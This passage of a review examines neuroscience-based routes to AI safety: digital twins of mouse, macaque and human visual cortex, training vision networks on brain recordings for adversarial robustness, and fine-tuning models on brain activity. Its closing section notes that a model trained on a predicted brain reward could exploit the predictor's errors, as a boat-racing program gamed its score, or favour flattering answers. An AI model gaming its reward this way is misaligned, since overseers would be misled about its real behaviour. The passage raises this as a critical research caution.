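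They extended the curves to project how much recording time it would take to reach an average FEVE of 80%. The estimates were about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1, and 26 hours for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway that responds to more complex shapes. A single session with modern electrodes lasts 3 or 4 hours at most. That is enough for macaque V1, but V4 would need implants that stay in place, or a method such as calcium imaging that lets researchers find the same cells again on later days.

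These figures are rough because the studies used different pictures and processed their data differently, and the team read some values off published graphs. Where a study gave only a correlation between predicted and actual responses, the team squared it to approximate FEVE. Differences between mice and monkeys in these figures may partly reflect differences between laboratories.

The formula also hides a difference between the twin's two parts. More recording from a neuron improves that neuron's readout, but a readout can only combine the features that the core supplies. If the core lacks the features a neuron responds to, accuracy levels off below 100% however long the recording lasts. Mineault and colleagues found in simulations that a poor core also slows the learning of the readout. They wrote the combined law as

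FEVE = *R*² σ(*a* log *t* + *b* log *R*² + *c*)

where *R*² is the highest score the core allows. With a core whose *R*² is 0.6, no neuron's prediction can get above 60%.

The core's ceiling follows its own S-curve, *R*² = σ(*a*′ log(*t* × neurons) + *c*′). Both slopes were estimated from an earlier study of mouse V1 by Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues, which had varied the amount of training data. The slope was 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core.

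These slopes mean little without the base of the logarithm, and the roadmap writes only "log". Its appendix indicates natural logarithms. There, Mineault and colleagues work out the law for a simple case, a linear readout with *M* weights, *N* observations and noise variance *s*², and get

FEVE ≈ *N* / (*N* + *Ms*²) = σ(log *N* − log *M* − log *s*²)

The second equality is true only for natural logarithms, because σ(ln *x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). The slope in this ideal case is exactly 1, close to the 1.13 found in real data.

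On the S-curve, a score of 50% corresponds to an input of 0 and a score of 80% to an input of ln 4, or about 1.39. To get from one to the other, the logarithm of the data has to grow by 1.39 divided by the slope. For the readout, that is 1.23, and e^1.23 is about 3.4, so it takes 3.4 times as much data. For the core, it is 9.24, and e^9.24 is about 10,000. (With base-10 logarithms the factors would be about 17 and nearly two billion.)

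The gap makes sense because a readout in the Lurz study had fewer than a hundred parameters and thousands of observations to fit them, whereas the core has to learn the whole nonlinear transformation from pixels to features. However, researchers can fit a neuron's readout only to recordings of that neuron, but they can train the core on every neuron and animal they have. Ten thousand times the data could mean a hundred times as many neurons, each recorded for a hundred times as long.

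If a core had reached 50% after one hour of recording from 1,000 neurons, it would need 10 million neuron-hours to reach 80%. That is about three times the 3.3 million neuron-hours of animal recordings that Mineault and colleagues counted in public archives, across all species and brain areas. The slope of 0.15 comes from one dataset and one type of network, and a better design could improve on it. Mineault and colleagues were still fairly optimistic. They concluded that with a rich core from many animals, two or three hours of recording should be enough to model individual neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques.

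### A shared core for the mouse

Wang and colleagues tested this idea. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained a single core on data from eight of them, using more than 900 minutes of responses from around 66,000 neurons to natural films. They added two modules to the usual design. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what the mouse saw, and the other adjusts for its running speed and pupil size. Removing either module reduced accuracy by less than 3%. They attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset.

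They then froze the core and used it in models of four new mice, fitting the rest of each model with between 4 and 76 minutes of film per mouse. For comparison, they trained models of the same mice from scratch. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise. The models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of data to pass 0.65 in every mouse, while those with the shared core needed less than 30.

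The tests on new kinds of stimulus are more informative, because the core had learned only from natural films. Wang and colleagues tried it on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of dots that drift together. The models with the shared core did better than the others on all of them. For the striped patches, they passed a correlation of 0.55 with 16 minutes of film, while the models trained from scratch needed more than an hour (76 minutes, according to Mineault and colleagues).

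The twin also reproduced classic laboratory measurements. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Wang and colleagues measured the preferred angle of about 30,000 neurons in three mice, then repeated the measurement on the twins. The two results typically differed by 4 degrees among the most strongly tuned 11% of neurons, and by 7 degrees among the most strongly tuned 43%. This agreement is impressive for a model that had never seen these stimuli, but the comparison excludes the many neurons with weak tuning.

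One of the twins models a mouse from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of the animal's visual cortex, then sliced the tissue and mapped its wiring with electron microscopes. They had time to collect only about 42 minutes of training data per session, so the shared core was especially useful. Wang and colleagues found that a neuron's readout weights also carried information about its anatomy. Using only these weights, a simple classifier correctly identified a neuron's visual area, out of four, 68% of the time (25% by chance) and its cell type, out of 11, 32% of the time (9% by chance).

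On the roadmap's scale, however, the model is some way from finished. Squaring a correlation of 0.65 gives a FEVE of about 42%. In the MICrONS sessions, the shared core produced correlations between 0.58 and 0.76, and the highest corresponds to a FEVE of about 58%. Reaching 80% would require a correlation of about 0.89. Films are harder to model than still images, which may explain part of the gap.

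A twin can also predict responses accurately while computing them differently from the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal stages of Wang and colleagues' network with methods that neuroscientists use on brains, such as grouping neurons that respond alike to the same stimuli. The network predicted responses reasonably well, but its processing of stimuli over time differed from the mouse's, so the study calls it only a "partial digital twin". This is a serious problem for the safety proposal, because if the twin and the mouse produce similar responses in different ways, studying the twin's internals may reveal little about why the mouse is robust.

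### The Enigma Project

Tolias, one of the senior researchers on the Wang study, leads the Enigma Project at Stanford University, which is trying to build much larger models of the same kind. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, the team trains networks of about a billion parameters on simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. The team plans to cover primates as well as mice. In Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, the team describes the model as both a tool for neuroscience and a source of designs for more efficient computer vision. Using those designs would make AI more capable, but would make it safer only if they were also more robust.

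The project's largest published test so far is OmniMouse, a model that Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. During training they hid parts of the data in 119 patterns and had the model fill in what was missing. The model can therefore predict neural activity from a film, from the neurons' own recent activity or from the activity of their neighbours. It can also predict the mouse's running speed and pupil size from neural activity. It beat the winning entries on three of the four tracks of the Sensorium competitions, public contests in predicting the activity of mouse neurons, and tied on the fourth.

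Willeke and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether brain models improve with size, as language models do. They trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters. One task was to predict a second of activity from the film and the preceding second of activity. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.34 at 80 million parameters, and stayed there at 300 million. Adding data helped more, with a 5-million-parameter model improving from 0.25 to 0.32 on the same task when the number of sessions rose from 8 to 323. These scores are lower than those of Wang and colleagues partly because they aren't corrected for noise.

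An improvement of 0.07 from forty times as many sessions is consistent with the roadmap's view that the core learns slowly. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is the limiting factor, and that even the mouse's relatively simple visual system requires richer and more varied recordings. They also suggest that larger datasets might bring sudden new abilities, as they did in language models. This is only an analogy for now, because their own curves show steady improvement. The result also suggests that a billion-parameter model would gain little from its size without more data.

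OmniMouse illustrates a conflict within the proposal. A twin is useful for safety mainly if researchers can understand it, but Willeke and colleagues list among OmniMouse's limitations that large transformers are hard to interpret, which restricts what biologists can learn from them. Benjamin Cowley and three co-authors worked on that problem in a study published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, they built an accurate model of macaque V4 by alternating between recording and training, then looked for much more compact models that could still predict the neurons' responses. For finding out how vision works, a small twin that researchers can understand may be more useful than a large one with a slightly better score.

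### Twins of the macaque

The monkey twins are smaller than the mouse ones. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), also from the Enigma Project, presents models of macaque V1 and V4 and uses them to describe in ordinary language what individual neurons respond to. The published twins include only neurons whose average responses the model predicted with a correlation above 0.4. That left 438 neurons in V1, or 84% of those recorded, but only 205 in V4, or 52%. V4 is harder to model, as the roadmap's projections also suggest.

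The cores of these two twins come from networks that engineers designed to recognise images. For V1, the team adjusted the core to fit the recordings. For V4, they left it unchanged and trained only the readouts. The V4 core was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had already undergone adversarial training. Reusing an image network is a sensible way to predict neurons' responses when data are scarce. But if the V4 twin resisted adversarial examples, the resistance would come from the engineers' training, not from the monkey's brain data. Researchers need to know which of a twin's properties came from the brain data before they can use it to learn about biological robustness.

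*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) describes another V4 twin, which predicts the average activity of patches of cortex 90 micrometres across rather than the activity of single neurons. The researchers trained it on images of the cortical surface from three macaques. Such a model can show how preferences for shape and texture are laid out across V4, but not what any one cell contributes.

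### TRIBE v2 and the human brain

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's visual cortex, so most human data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model of such data as a "digital twin of human neural activity". The model predicts activity across the whole brain in response to video, sound and text.

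d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, did not train a visual system from brain data. They passed each film or podcast through three existing AI models, one each for video, audio and text, and trained a further network to turn the outputs into predicted fMRI signals. The full dataset has 1,117.7 hours of recordings from 720 people. Only 25 of those people, with about 450 hours between them, provided the original training data. The other 695 served to test whether the model worked on strangers.

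For people who were not in its training data, TRIBE v2 predicted the group's average response better than most individual members' own scans did. In the dataset with the cleanest signal, its correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice that of the typical participant. Individual scans are very noisy, so outperforming them is easier than it sounds. After further training on at most an hour of one person's data, the model also predicted that person's responses two to four times better than a standard linear model trained from scratch on the same person. Accuracy kept rising as d'Ascoli and colleagues added data, with no sign of levelling off.

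They also repeated some well-known experiments on the model. When they showed it faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each. It reproduced several findings about language, such as a stronger response in the left hemisphere to sentences than to lists of words.

An independent audit by Strawa (2026), *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that TRIBE v2 lacked more basic features. In a real brain, neighbouring points in the early visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and the left half of the view goes to the right side of the brain. Strawa showed the model the rotating wedges and flickering half-screens that neuroscientists use to map this layout, and found no map of direction in the visual field and no difference between left and right.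 He had first tested the method on an artificial model that contained a map, and it recovered the map almost perfectly.

Strawa had expected the failure because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame before predicting the brain's response, which discards most of the information about where things are. He had no such explanation for a similar failure in hearing. The primary auditory cortex is laid out by pitch, but in TRIBE v2 the preferred pitches in the auditory areas all fell within a small fraction of an octave. The model did well on motion. MT+, an area that specialises in motion, covers 0.42% of the cortex and contained 22% of the model's most motion-sensitive points. That share fell to 10.7% when he removed a silent audio track from the clips, which is odd for a model of vision.

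Strawa concludes that experiments on TRIBE v2 are reasonable when they depend on what a stimulus contains but unsupported when they depend on where the stimulus is. The model is therefore poorly suited to studying adversarial examples, which work through small changes at particular places in an image. By contrast, the readouts in Wang and colleagues' mouse twin each learn a position in the image, and they recovered the map of the visual field in mouse cortex.

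In 2024, Mineault and colleagues gave a more general reason for caution about fMRI. Each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and many different models fit such data equally well. By their working definition, a sensory twin typically learns from single neurons, so TRIBE v2 is at most loosely related to the mouse and monkey models.

### Familiar images, frozen brains and other species

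Most of the evidence for digital twins comes from test stimuli that resemble the training stimuli. When a twin is trained on photographs, a high score on new photographs is weak evidence that it would handle very different inputs, which is what robustness requires. Wang and colleagues' tests on dots, stripes and noise are the best attempt so far to address this problem, but those are standard laboratory stimuli that were not designed to be adversarial.

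A digital twin also stops changing once training ends, whereas a real visual cortex keeps learning. The twin's core combines recording sessions from many animals. Mineault and colleagues expect that models that learn, or that capture one particular individual, will need more data, but they don't forecast how much. The animals in these recordings mostly watched passively with their heads fixed. Wang and colleagues name freely moving animals and natural behaviour as the next step.

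Researchers also have to choose which species to model. Macaques have stood in for people in vision research for decades, and their visual systems are similar to ours but not identical. Mice are a less obvious choice. Their eyesight is far blurrier than ours, so a mouse might ignore tiny changes to an image simply because it can't see them. For a human twin, Mineault and colleagues suggest training first on recordings from macaque neurons and then fine-tuning on human brain scans. They think human hearing could be easier to model, because work on speech implants is likely to produce recordings directly from the auditory cortex.

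They measure the resources required in hours of recording and don't give a price for a twin. Willeke and colleagues also treat neural data as the main constraint, so they tested whether larger models could make better use of the recordings they already had.

Recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images may be the most useful ones for safety, but hardly anyone has made them, and Mineault and colleagues identify this lack as a bottleneck. They propose an inception loop, in which researchers generate images that fool the twin, show them to the animal, record how its neurons respond, and retrain the twin on the results. If the animal's neurons barely react to an image that fools the twin, the researchers have found a specific difference between the two and can start looking for its cause.

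## Training vision models on brain recordings to make them robust

In *neural data augmentation*, researchers add recorded brain activity to a vision network's training signal so that its internal representations become more like the brain's. If a person can't tell an image from its adversarial copy, their visual cortex presumably responds to both in much the same way. The hypothesis is that a network with similar internal activity should also treat the two images alike. If the method works, engineers could copy the cortex's robustness without first finding out where it comes from.

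Mineault and colleagues describe the problem in terms of features, the patterns in an image that help to predict its label. Some features, such as the outline of a dog's head, still predict the label when the pixels change slightly. Others, such as a faint texture common in photographs of dogs, work equally well on ordinary images but fail after a slight change. Networks rely on both kinds because fragile features greatly outnumber robust ones and standard training selects only for accuracy. Evolution favoured animals that could see in varied conditions, so training a network on recordings from their brains might lead it to use more robust features.

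### Attacks and defences

In the strongest attacks, someone who knows a network's weights looks for the small change δ to an image *x* that most increases the network's loss on the correct label *y*:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. Researchers usually measure the change by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale is 1/255. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so changing each by one step gives an L∞ norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5.

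A common attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in repeated small steps that raise the model's loss. If a step exceeds the limit on total change, the method brings the image back within it. Attackers who don't know the model's weights can still succeed by submitting many altered images and watching how the output changes. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person.

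Noise, blur and fog also cause errors, but unlike attacks, they aren't designed to do the most damage. In an image with 150,528 values, a random change is almost never close to the worst one, so a network can tolerate heavy noise and still be easy to attack. Several of the best-known results with brain data are about robustness to noise.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images to fool the network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing power, tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, and protects best against the kind of attack used in training. Mineault and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of tiny photographs, had needed about as much computing power as GPT-3.5 and still lagged behind people. They also cited a forecast that human-level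 robustness on ImageNet, a much larger collection, would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. Even a modest gain from brain data could therefore be valuable.

### Matching similarities in mouse cortex

Li, Brendel and colleagues, including Tolias, reported the first of the main experiments in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. They then trained an artificial network to treat images as similar when the mouse's neural responses to them were similar, rather than to reproduce the responses of individual neurons.

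For images *i* and *j*, they wrote the responses of all the neurons as two lists of numbers, subtracted the average response, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the lists. This similarity, *S*ᵢⱼ, is near 1 when both images excite the same neurons. They calculated the same quantity from the network's own features and trained the network on a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + α [arctanh *S*ᵢⱼ(network) − arctanh *S*ᵢⱼ(brain)]²

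The first term rewards correct labels, and the second penalises differences between the model's image similarities and the mouse's. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and α sets the weight of the second term. Most images appeared only once, which made the recorded similarities very noisy, so the team first trained a digital twin on the responses and used its predictions instead.

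The network trained with mouse data labelled about 50% of test images correctly under heavy random noise, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, and lost only a little accuracy on clean images. Its gain against adversarial attacks was much smaller. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that produced a wrong label, then took the median. By the L∞ measure, the median was 0.0025 for the ordinary network and 0.0034 for the one trained with mouse data, or 0.64 and 0.87 of a brightness step. The best adversarially trained network they cited reached 0.029, more than seven steps.

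About half of that small gain didn't depend on the mouse's neural responses. When the team shuffled the similarities among the image pairs, the median was still 0.0030. Some of the benefit may come from giving the network any second task that stops it from fitting the labels too closely.

The rest of the benefit may not require recordings from mice. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) compared the V1 similarities from this experiment with similarities calculated from the images' pixels, and found a correlation of 0.83. This is plausible because V1 responds mostly to simple local features such as edges. The paper proposes training networks on a version of the pixel similarities, which take very little effort to obtain.

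Li and colleagues defended their method on other grounds, noting that adversarial training targets one measure of perturbation size and often helps less with others, whereas training on mouse data improved robustness on several measures without targeting any of them. They also expected recordings from areas beyond V1 to help more.

### A fixed model of V1

Engineers can also build what neuroscientists know about V1 into the network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues first measured how well the features of 30 image networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted the responses better also tended to keep more of their accuracy under weak attacks (*r* = 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

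They then replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed block that imitates V1, the VOneBlock. An image passes through three stages:

- A bank of filters detects striped patches of many sizes and orientations. The team drew these properties at random from published measurements of macaque neurons.
- Half of the 512 channels behave like V1's "simple cells", which respond to stripes at an exact position. The others behave like "complex cells", which tolerate small shifts.
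- Random noise turns each response *r* into *r* + √*r* · *z*, where *z* is a random number with a variance of 1. The variance of the noise therefore equals the response, as it roughly does in real neurons.

The rest of the network learns from labelled photographs in the usual way, and no part of the network is trained on brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues list the 102 neurons as this method's neural dataset, but the method's developers used them only to compare models.

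The versions with a VOneBlock kept a good part of their accuracy under attacks that reduced ordinary networks almost to guessing. Much of this robustness came from the noise, which is a reason for some suspicion, because noise can obstruct the attacker's calculation without making the network any sturdier. Earlier defences of this kind often failed once attackers averaged over the randomness, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten estimates of the gradient at every step of the attack. They also switched the noise off only during the attack, and a large share of the robustness remained. They concluded that training with noise had led the later layers to learn better features.

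*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that such noisy networks' responses to clean and attacked images overlapped. When an attack moves a response no further than the noise does, the later layers are unlikely to treat it differently. The same overlap makes different images harder to tell apart, so the noise reduces accuracy somewhat on clean images. Noise also protected networks that process sound. Neuroscience contributed an idea here rather than data, since engineers can add noise without recording from any animal.

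In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), Piper, Oliveira and Marques extended the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex. They aimed to make models robust to common image corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

### Predicting neurons while labelling images

A third approach trains one network to do two jobs. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques that had viewed some 24,000 photographs. Their network labelled images and also predicted the neurons' responses, and the two tasks shared its early layers. Like Li and colleagues, they first trained a model of the neurons and used its noise-free predictions as the target. The combined loss was

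*L* = *L*(labels)/σ₁² + *L*(neurons)/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The network learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters, and they set the balance between the tasks. The logarithms prevent it from lowering the loss just by making both values very large.

Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 common corruptions, none of which had appeared in training. It did better than an ordinary network on 9 of them, mostly noise, blur and digital distortion, but not on weather effects such as fog. Training on shuffled responses gave no benefit. They did not test adversarial attacks, so their result supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis.

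Safarani and colleagues also tried to find out what the network had learned. They had it reconstruct noisy pictures from its internal activity, and limited the total contrast so that the reconstructions would favor whatever its features responded to most. The ordinary network reproduced much of the noise, while the network trained with monkey data put more of the contrast into edges and the main objects. A simple preference for coarse over fine detail did not fully account for the difference. They note that the link between this emphasis and robustness is only a correlation.

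Mineault and colleagues also list an experiment with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects, where neurons respond to complex shapes. Researchers rewarded a network for matching the overall structure of 188 macaque neurons' responses to 2,880 images. The gains in robustness were fairly large and partly carried over to a different collection of photographs. But the L∞ attacks could change each pixel by only 0.001 to 0.002, at most half a brightness step.

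The table gives the gains that Mineault and colleagues list for the four experiments.

| Experiment | Source of brain-likeness | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Random noise | 22.5% on CIFAR-10, 12.9% on CIFAR-100 |
| Macaque IT experiment | 188 neurons | Weak adversarial attacks | 13.3% to 20.9% on similar images, 9.6% to 11.1% on a new collection |
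| Dapello and colleagues | Published properties of macaque V1 | Stronger adversarial attacks | 18.1% to 37.1%, depending on the network |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 macaque V1 neurons | Common corruptions | 9.0% |

The images, networks and tests all differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Safarani and colleagues score robustness as a ratio to the ordinary network's accuracy, so their 9% may not be in the same units as the other figures.

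### The choice of comparison

All these gains are measured against networks with no defence. Mineault and colleagues criticise the literature for this, since someone who needs a robust system would already be using adversarial training. In the mouse experiment, using brain data closed only about 3% of the robustness gap between the undefended network and the adversarially trained one.

Dapello and colleagues compared their best-known VOneBlock network with one that had adversarial training and another designed to resist corruptions. Each of the other two did best on the kind of test it was designed for but gained little on the other. The VOneBlock network improved on both, and its average over attacks and corruptions was 3.3 percentage points above the next best. The lead grew to 5.3 points when they included accuracy on clean images. This makes the VOneBlock a good general-purpose defence,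 but adversarial training was still better against a deliberate attacker.

Researchers also need to compare real recordings with shuffled ones, and these comparisons have given mixed results. Shuffled data gave part of the benefit in mice and none in Safarani's monkeys. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used recordings of about 100 V1 neurons from each of several anaesthetised monkeys. Shuffled data improved ordinary accuracy as much as real data did, but real data gave more protection against attacks. These results give some evidence that the content of the recordings matters for robustness, though nobody has a settled explanation of why recordings made with clean images should help models handle altered images.

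### A simulated brain as teacher

To find out how much brain data could help in principle, Mineault and colleagues used an artificial "teacher" network in place of the brain, because real recordings are scarce and noisy. The data came from MNIST-1D, a set of simple computer-generated signals available in any quantity. They first trained a small teacher adversarially, which made it robust. They then trained "student" networks in several ways and attacked them with perturbations of size ε = 0.16.

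A student that learned only from the teacher's labels corresponds to ordinary training. Another also had to match the teacher's pattern of similarities between inputs at each of three layers, much as Li and colleagues had done with the mouse. All the inputs for this matching were clean. A third student had adversarial training instead. With the smallest training set, their accuracy under attack was:

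| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

The result supports the basic idea. A student network trained to match a robust network's responses to clean inputs gained 17 points, compared with 23 from adversarial training, even though it never trained on an attacked input. But combining the two methods added at most one point over adversarial training alone, which makes the case for recording from brains much weaker than the 17 points might suggest. Mineault and colleagues argue that even one point is worth having, because gaining it through adversarial training alone could take about twice as much computing.

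They repeated the experiment with the photographs in CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity. The benefit shrank as the noise grew, and eventually vanished. A little arithmetic shows why. If each response combines a signal of variance *s*² with independent noise of variance *n*², the measured similarity of two images is, on average, roughly

true similarity × *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

When the noise is as strong as the signal, a true similarity of 0.8 is measured as 0.4. Random scatter makes the differences between pairs even harder to detect, so the student model has little to copy.

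Real neurons are noisy enough to make this a serious problem. Li and colleagues found that similarities from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with those from repeated ones. When they trained a network directly on the single presentations, it lost most of its robustness to noise. Repetition helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many presentations, and each repeat uses time that could go to a new image. The predictions of Li and colleagues' digital twin correlated at 0.73 with the repeated measurements. Mineault and colleagues therefore see removing noise as a practical use for twins, even before anyone understands how they work.

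A digital twin has errors of its own, though. It is trained on clean images, and its predictions for images close to those could be wrong in exactly the directions an attacker would exploit. The simulation was easier than a real experiment in other ways too. The student could match every unit in three layers of the teacher, whereas an experimenter records a small sample of neurons, usually from one area. Most importantly, Mineault and colleagues knew that the teacher was robust because they had made it robust, but a real brain's robustness has to be tested.

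### Monkey neurons under attack

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, made that check in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Attacking a neuron is difficult because nobody knows its "weights", so the team used what amounts to an inception loop. For six days, they used a model of 21 recording sites in a macaque's IT to design an image change for each site, then retrained the model on the monkey's responses. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold.

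For each site they measured

sensitivity = (average largest change in response within the limit ε) / σ

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies from one clean image to another. Dividing by σ lets them compare a neuron's spikes with the arbitrary units of an artificial network. They made the same measurement in the layer of each artificial network just before the final decision.

The monkey's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. This comparison favours the monkey. The attacks on the networks used full knowledge of their weights, while the attacks on the IT sites relied on an imperfect model, and a better model could only have made the sites look more sensitive.

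Changes to an image with an L2 norm of 1, less than the roughly 1.73 it takes to turn one pixel from black to white, measurably altered the neurons' responses. When the team asked 50 people whether pairs of images were identical, they were right 51% of the time for changes of this size, where guessing would give 50%. At norms of roughly 2.5 to 4, the team could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its favourite. At a norm of 10, the average response was 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the favourite images. The altered pictures mostly did not look like the favourite category.

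This is the strongest evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. If single neurons in IT are no more robust than units in an adversarially trained network, copying them one by one can't be expected to produce a more robust network. However, Guo and colleagues tested only a small number of sites and attacked each one separately. An image that greatly changes one neuron's response may leave thousands of others nearly unchanged, and the monkey may still recognise the object. Guo and colleagues suggest that IT as a whole, or an area that reads its output, might correct such errors. If so, matching the pattern of activity across a population, as Li and colleagues did in V1, could still transfer some robustness. But experimenters would have to record enough neurons to capture the correction, and they don't yet know where it happens.

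### Whether adversarial images fool people

Guo and colleagues also raise the possibility that primate vision is less robust than it seems. Experimenters can show a person randomly altered images, but they can't calculate which alteration would mislead that person most, so people may have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool a group of artificial networks, and found that the same changes affected the choices of people who saw the images only briefly. Li Yuan and colleagues reported a related experiment on monkeys' neurons and behaviour in 2020. Both studies used much larger changes than Guo and colleagues did. Elsayed's study let each pixel value change by up to 32 brightness steps, which Guo and colleagues convert to an L2 norm of 48.7. The changes in Yuan's study had L2 norms from 21.4 to 43 and were plainly visible.

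People's mistakes are unsurprising when the changes are this large. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a norm above 20 is enough to paste a different object into the picture, which would change anyone's answer. These studies show that artificial networks and people share some weaknesses, but not that people are vulnerable to the minute changes that defeat ordinary networks. Guo and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question by refining attacks on people's judgements over many rounds, as they did with the monkey's neurons. Mineault and colleagues also want large online experiments to map which changes people resist. Until someone runs such experiments, engineers who hope to copy human robustness are partly assuming that it exists.

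### Visual errors in current models

AI vision has improved greatly since most of these experiments, but some of its remaining errors occur without adversarial input. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

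The pictures of the mugs and the neon sign were ordinary, and nobody had altered them to exploit a particular model's weights, as in an adversarial attack. The models got the visible content wrong, often only on some tries. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those in everyday use. Because they didn't attack the models, a high score on their test isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

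*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. It covers skills from reading text to following moving objects. The methods tested so far seem poorly suited to correcting these errors, because V1 responds to edges and textures, and a network that represents them as a monkey does could still miscount the objects in an image.

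Human vision is also not always more accurate than a model's. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out how the objects in a scene are arranged after something has moved. On questions such as which object is closer to another, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near a given one, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The gaps are approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People did worst when the movement changed the order of objects in depth, scoring 54%, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. A model trained to match people closely on this task might learn to make the same mistake.

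## Fine-tuning AI on human brain activity and judgements

Brain recordings of language or moral judgement have to come from people, because mice and monkeys can't provide them. Mineault and colleagues assess one way to use such recordings, which they call *brain-informed process supervision*. Researchers would fine-tune an existing AI model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, with human brain activity as part of the training signal.

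### What brain activity might add to behaviour

Most of the data used to train today's AI models record what people did. A chatbot learns first from text that people wrote and then, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, from people's ratings of its answers. A rating shows which answer someone preferred but very little about how they decided. A model can learn to reproduce such choices through a shortcut that works on the training examples but fails on unfamiliar ones.

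Developers sometimes counter this with process supervision, rewarding a model for correct intermediate steps as well as a correct final answer. This has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, but good examples of the steps are tedious and expensive to collect. Brain activity changes while a person decides, so a recording might capture some of the steps without anyone writing them down.

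Mineault and colleagues expect fine-tuning on brain data to help most where people can't easily supply labels, as with moral judgements and long-term decisions. Drivers avoid accidents by reflex and can't say exactly how, and people are similarly bad at explaining their social intuitions. Sometimes a person's hidden state, such as intent, malice or sycophancy, matters in itself, as does whether it matches their behaviour. If an annotator approves an answer they privately doubt, the rating is misleading, but a brain recording might show the doubt.

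Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, puts one version of the idea into a formula. Ordinary feedback training adjusts a model to increase a reward *r* that another network has learned from people's ratings. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, would add a score *B* from brain regions that track value. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the model would then maximise the average of

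*r*(*x*, *y*) + α*B*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

π is the probability the model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and the last term keeps the two from drifting far apart. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. During training the model produces many answers that nobody has read in a scanner, so another network would have to predict *B*. A model trained to raise a predicted score can learn to exploit the predictor's errors, much as the boat-racing program exploited its scoring system. Activity that tracks value may also rise as readily for a flattering answer as for an honest one. Donoso presents the formula as a framework and has not tested it.

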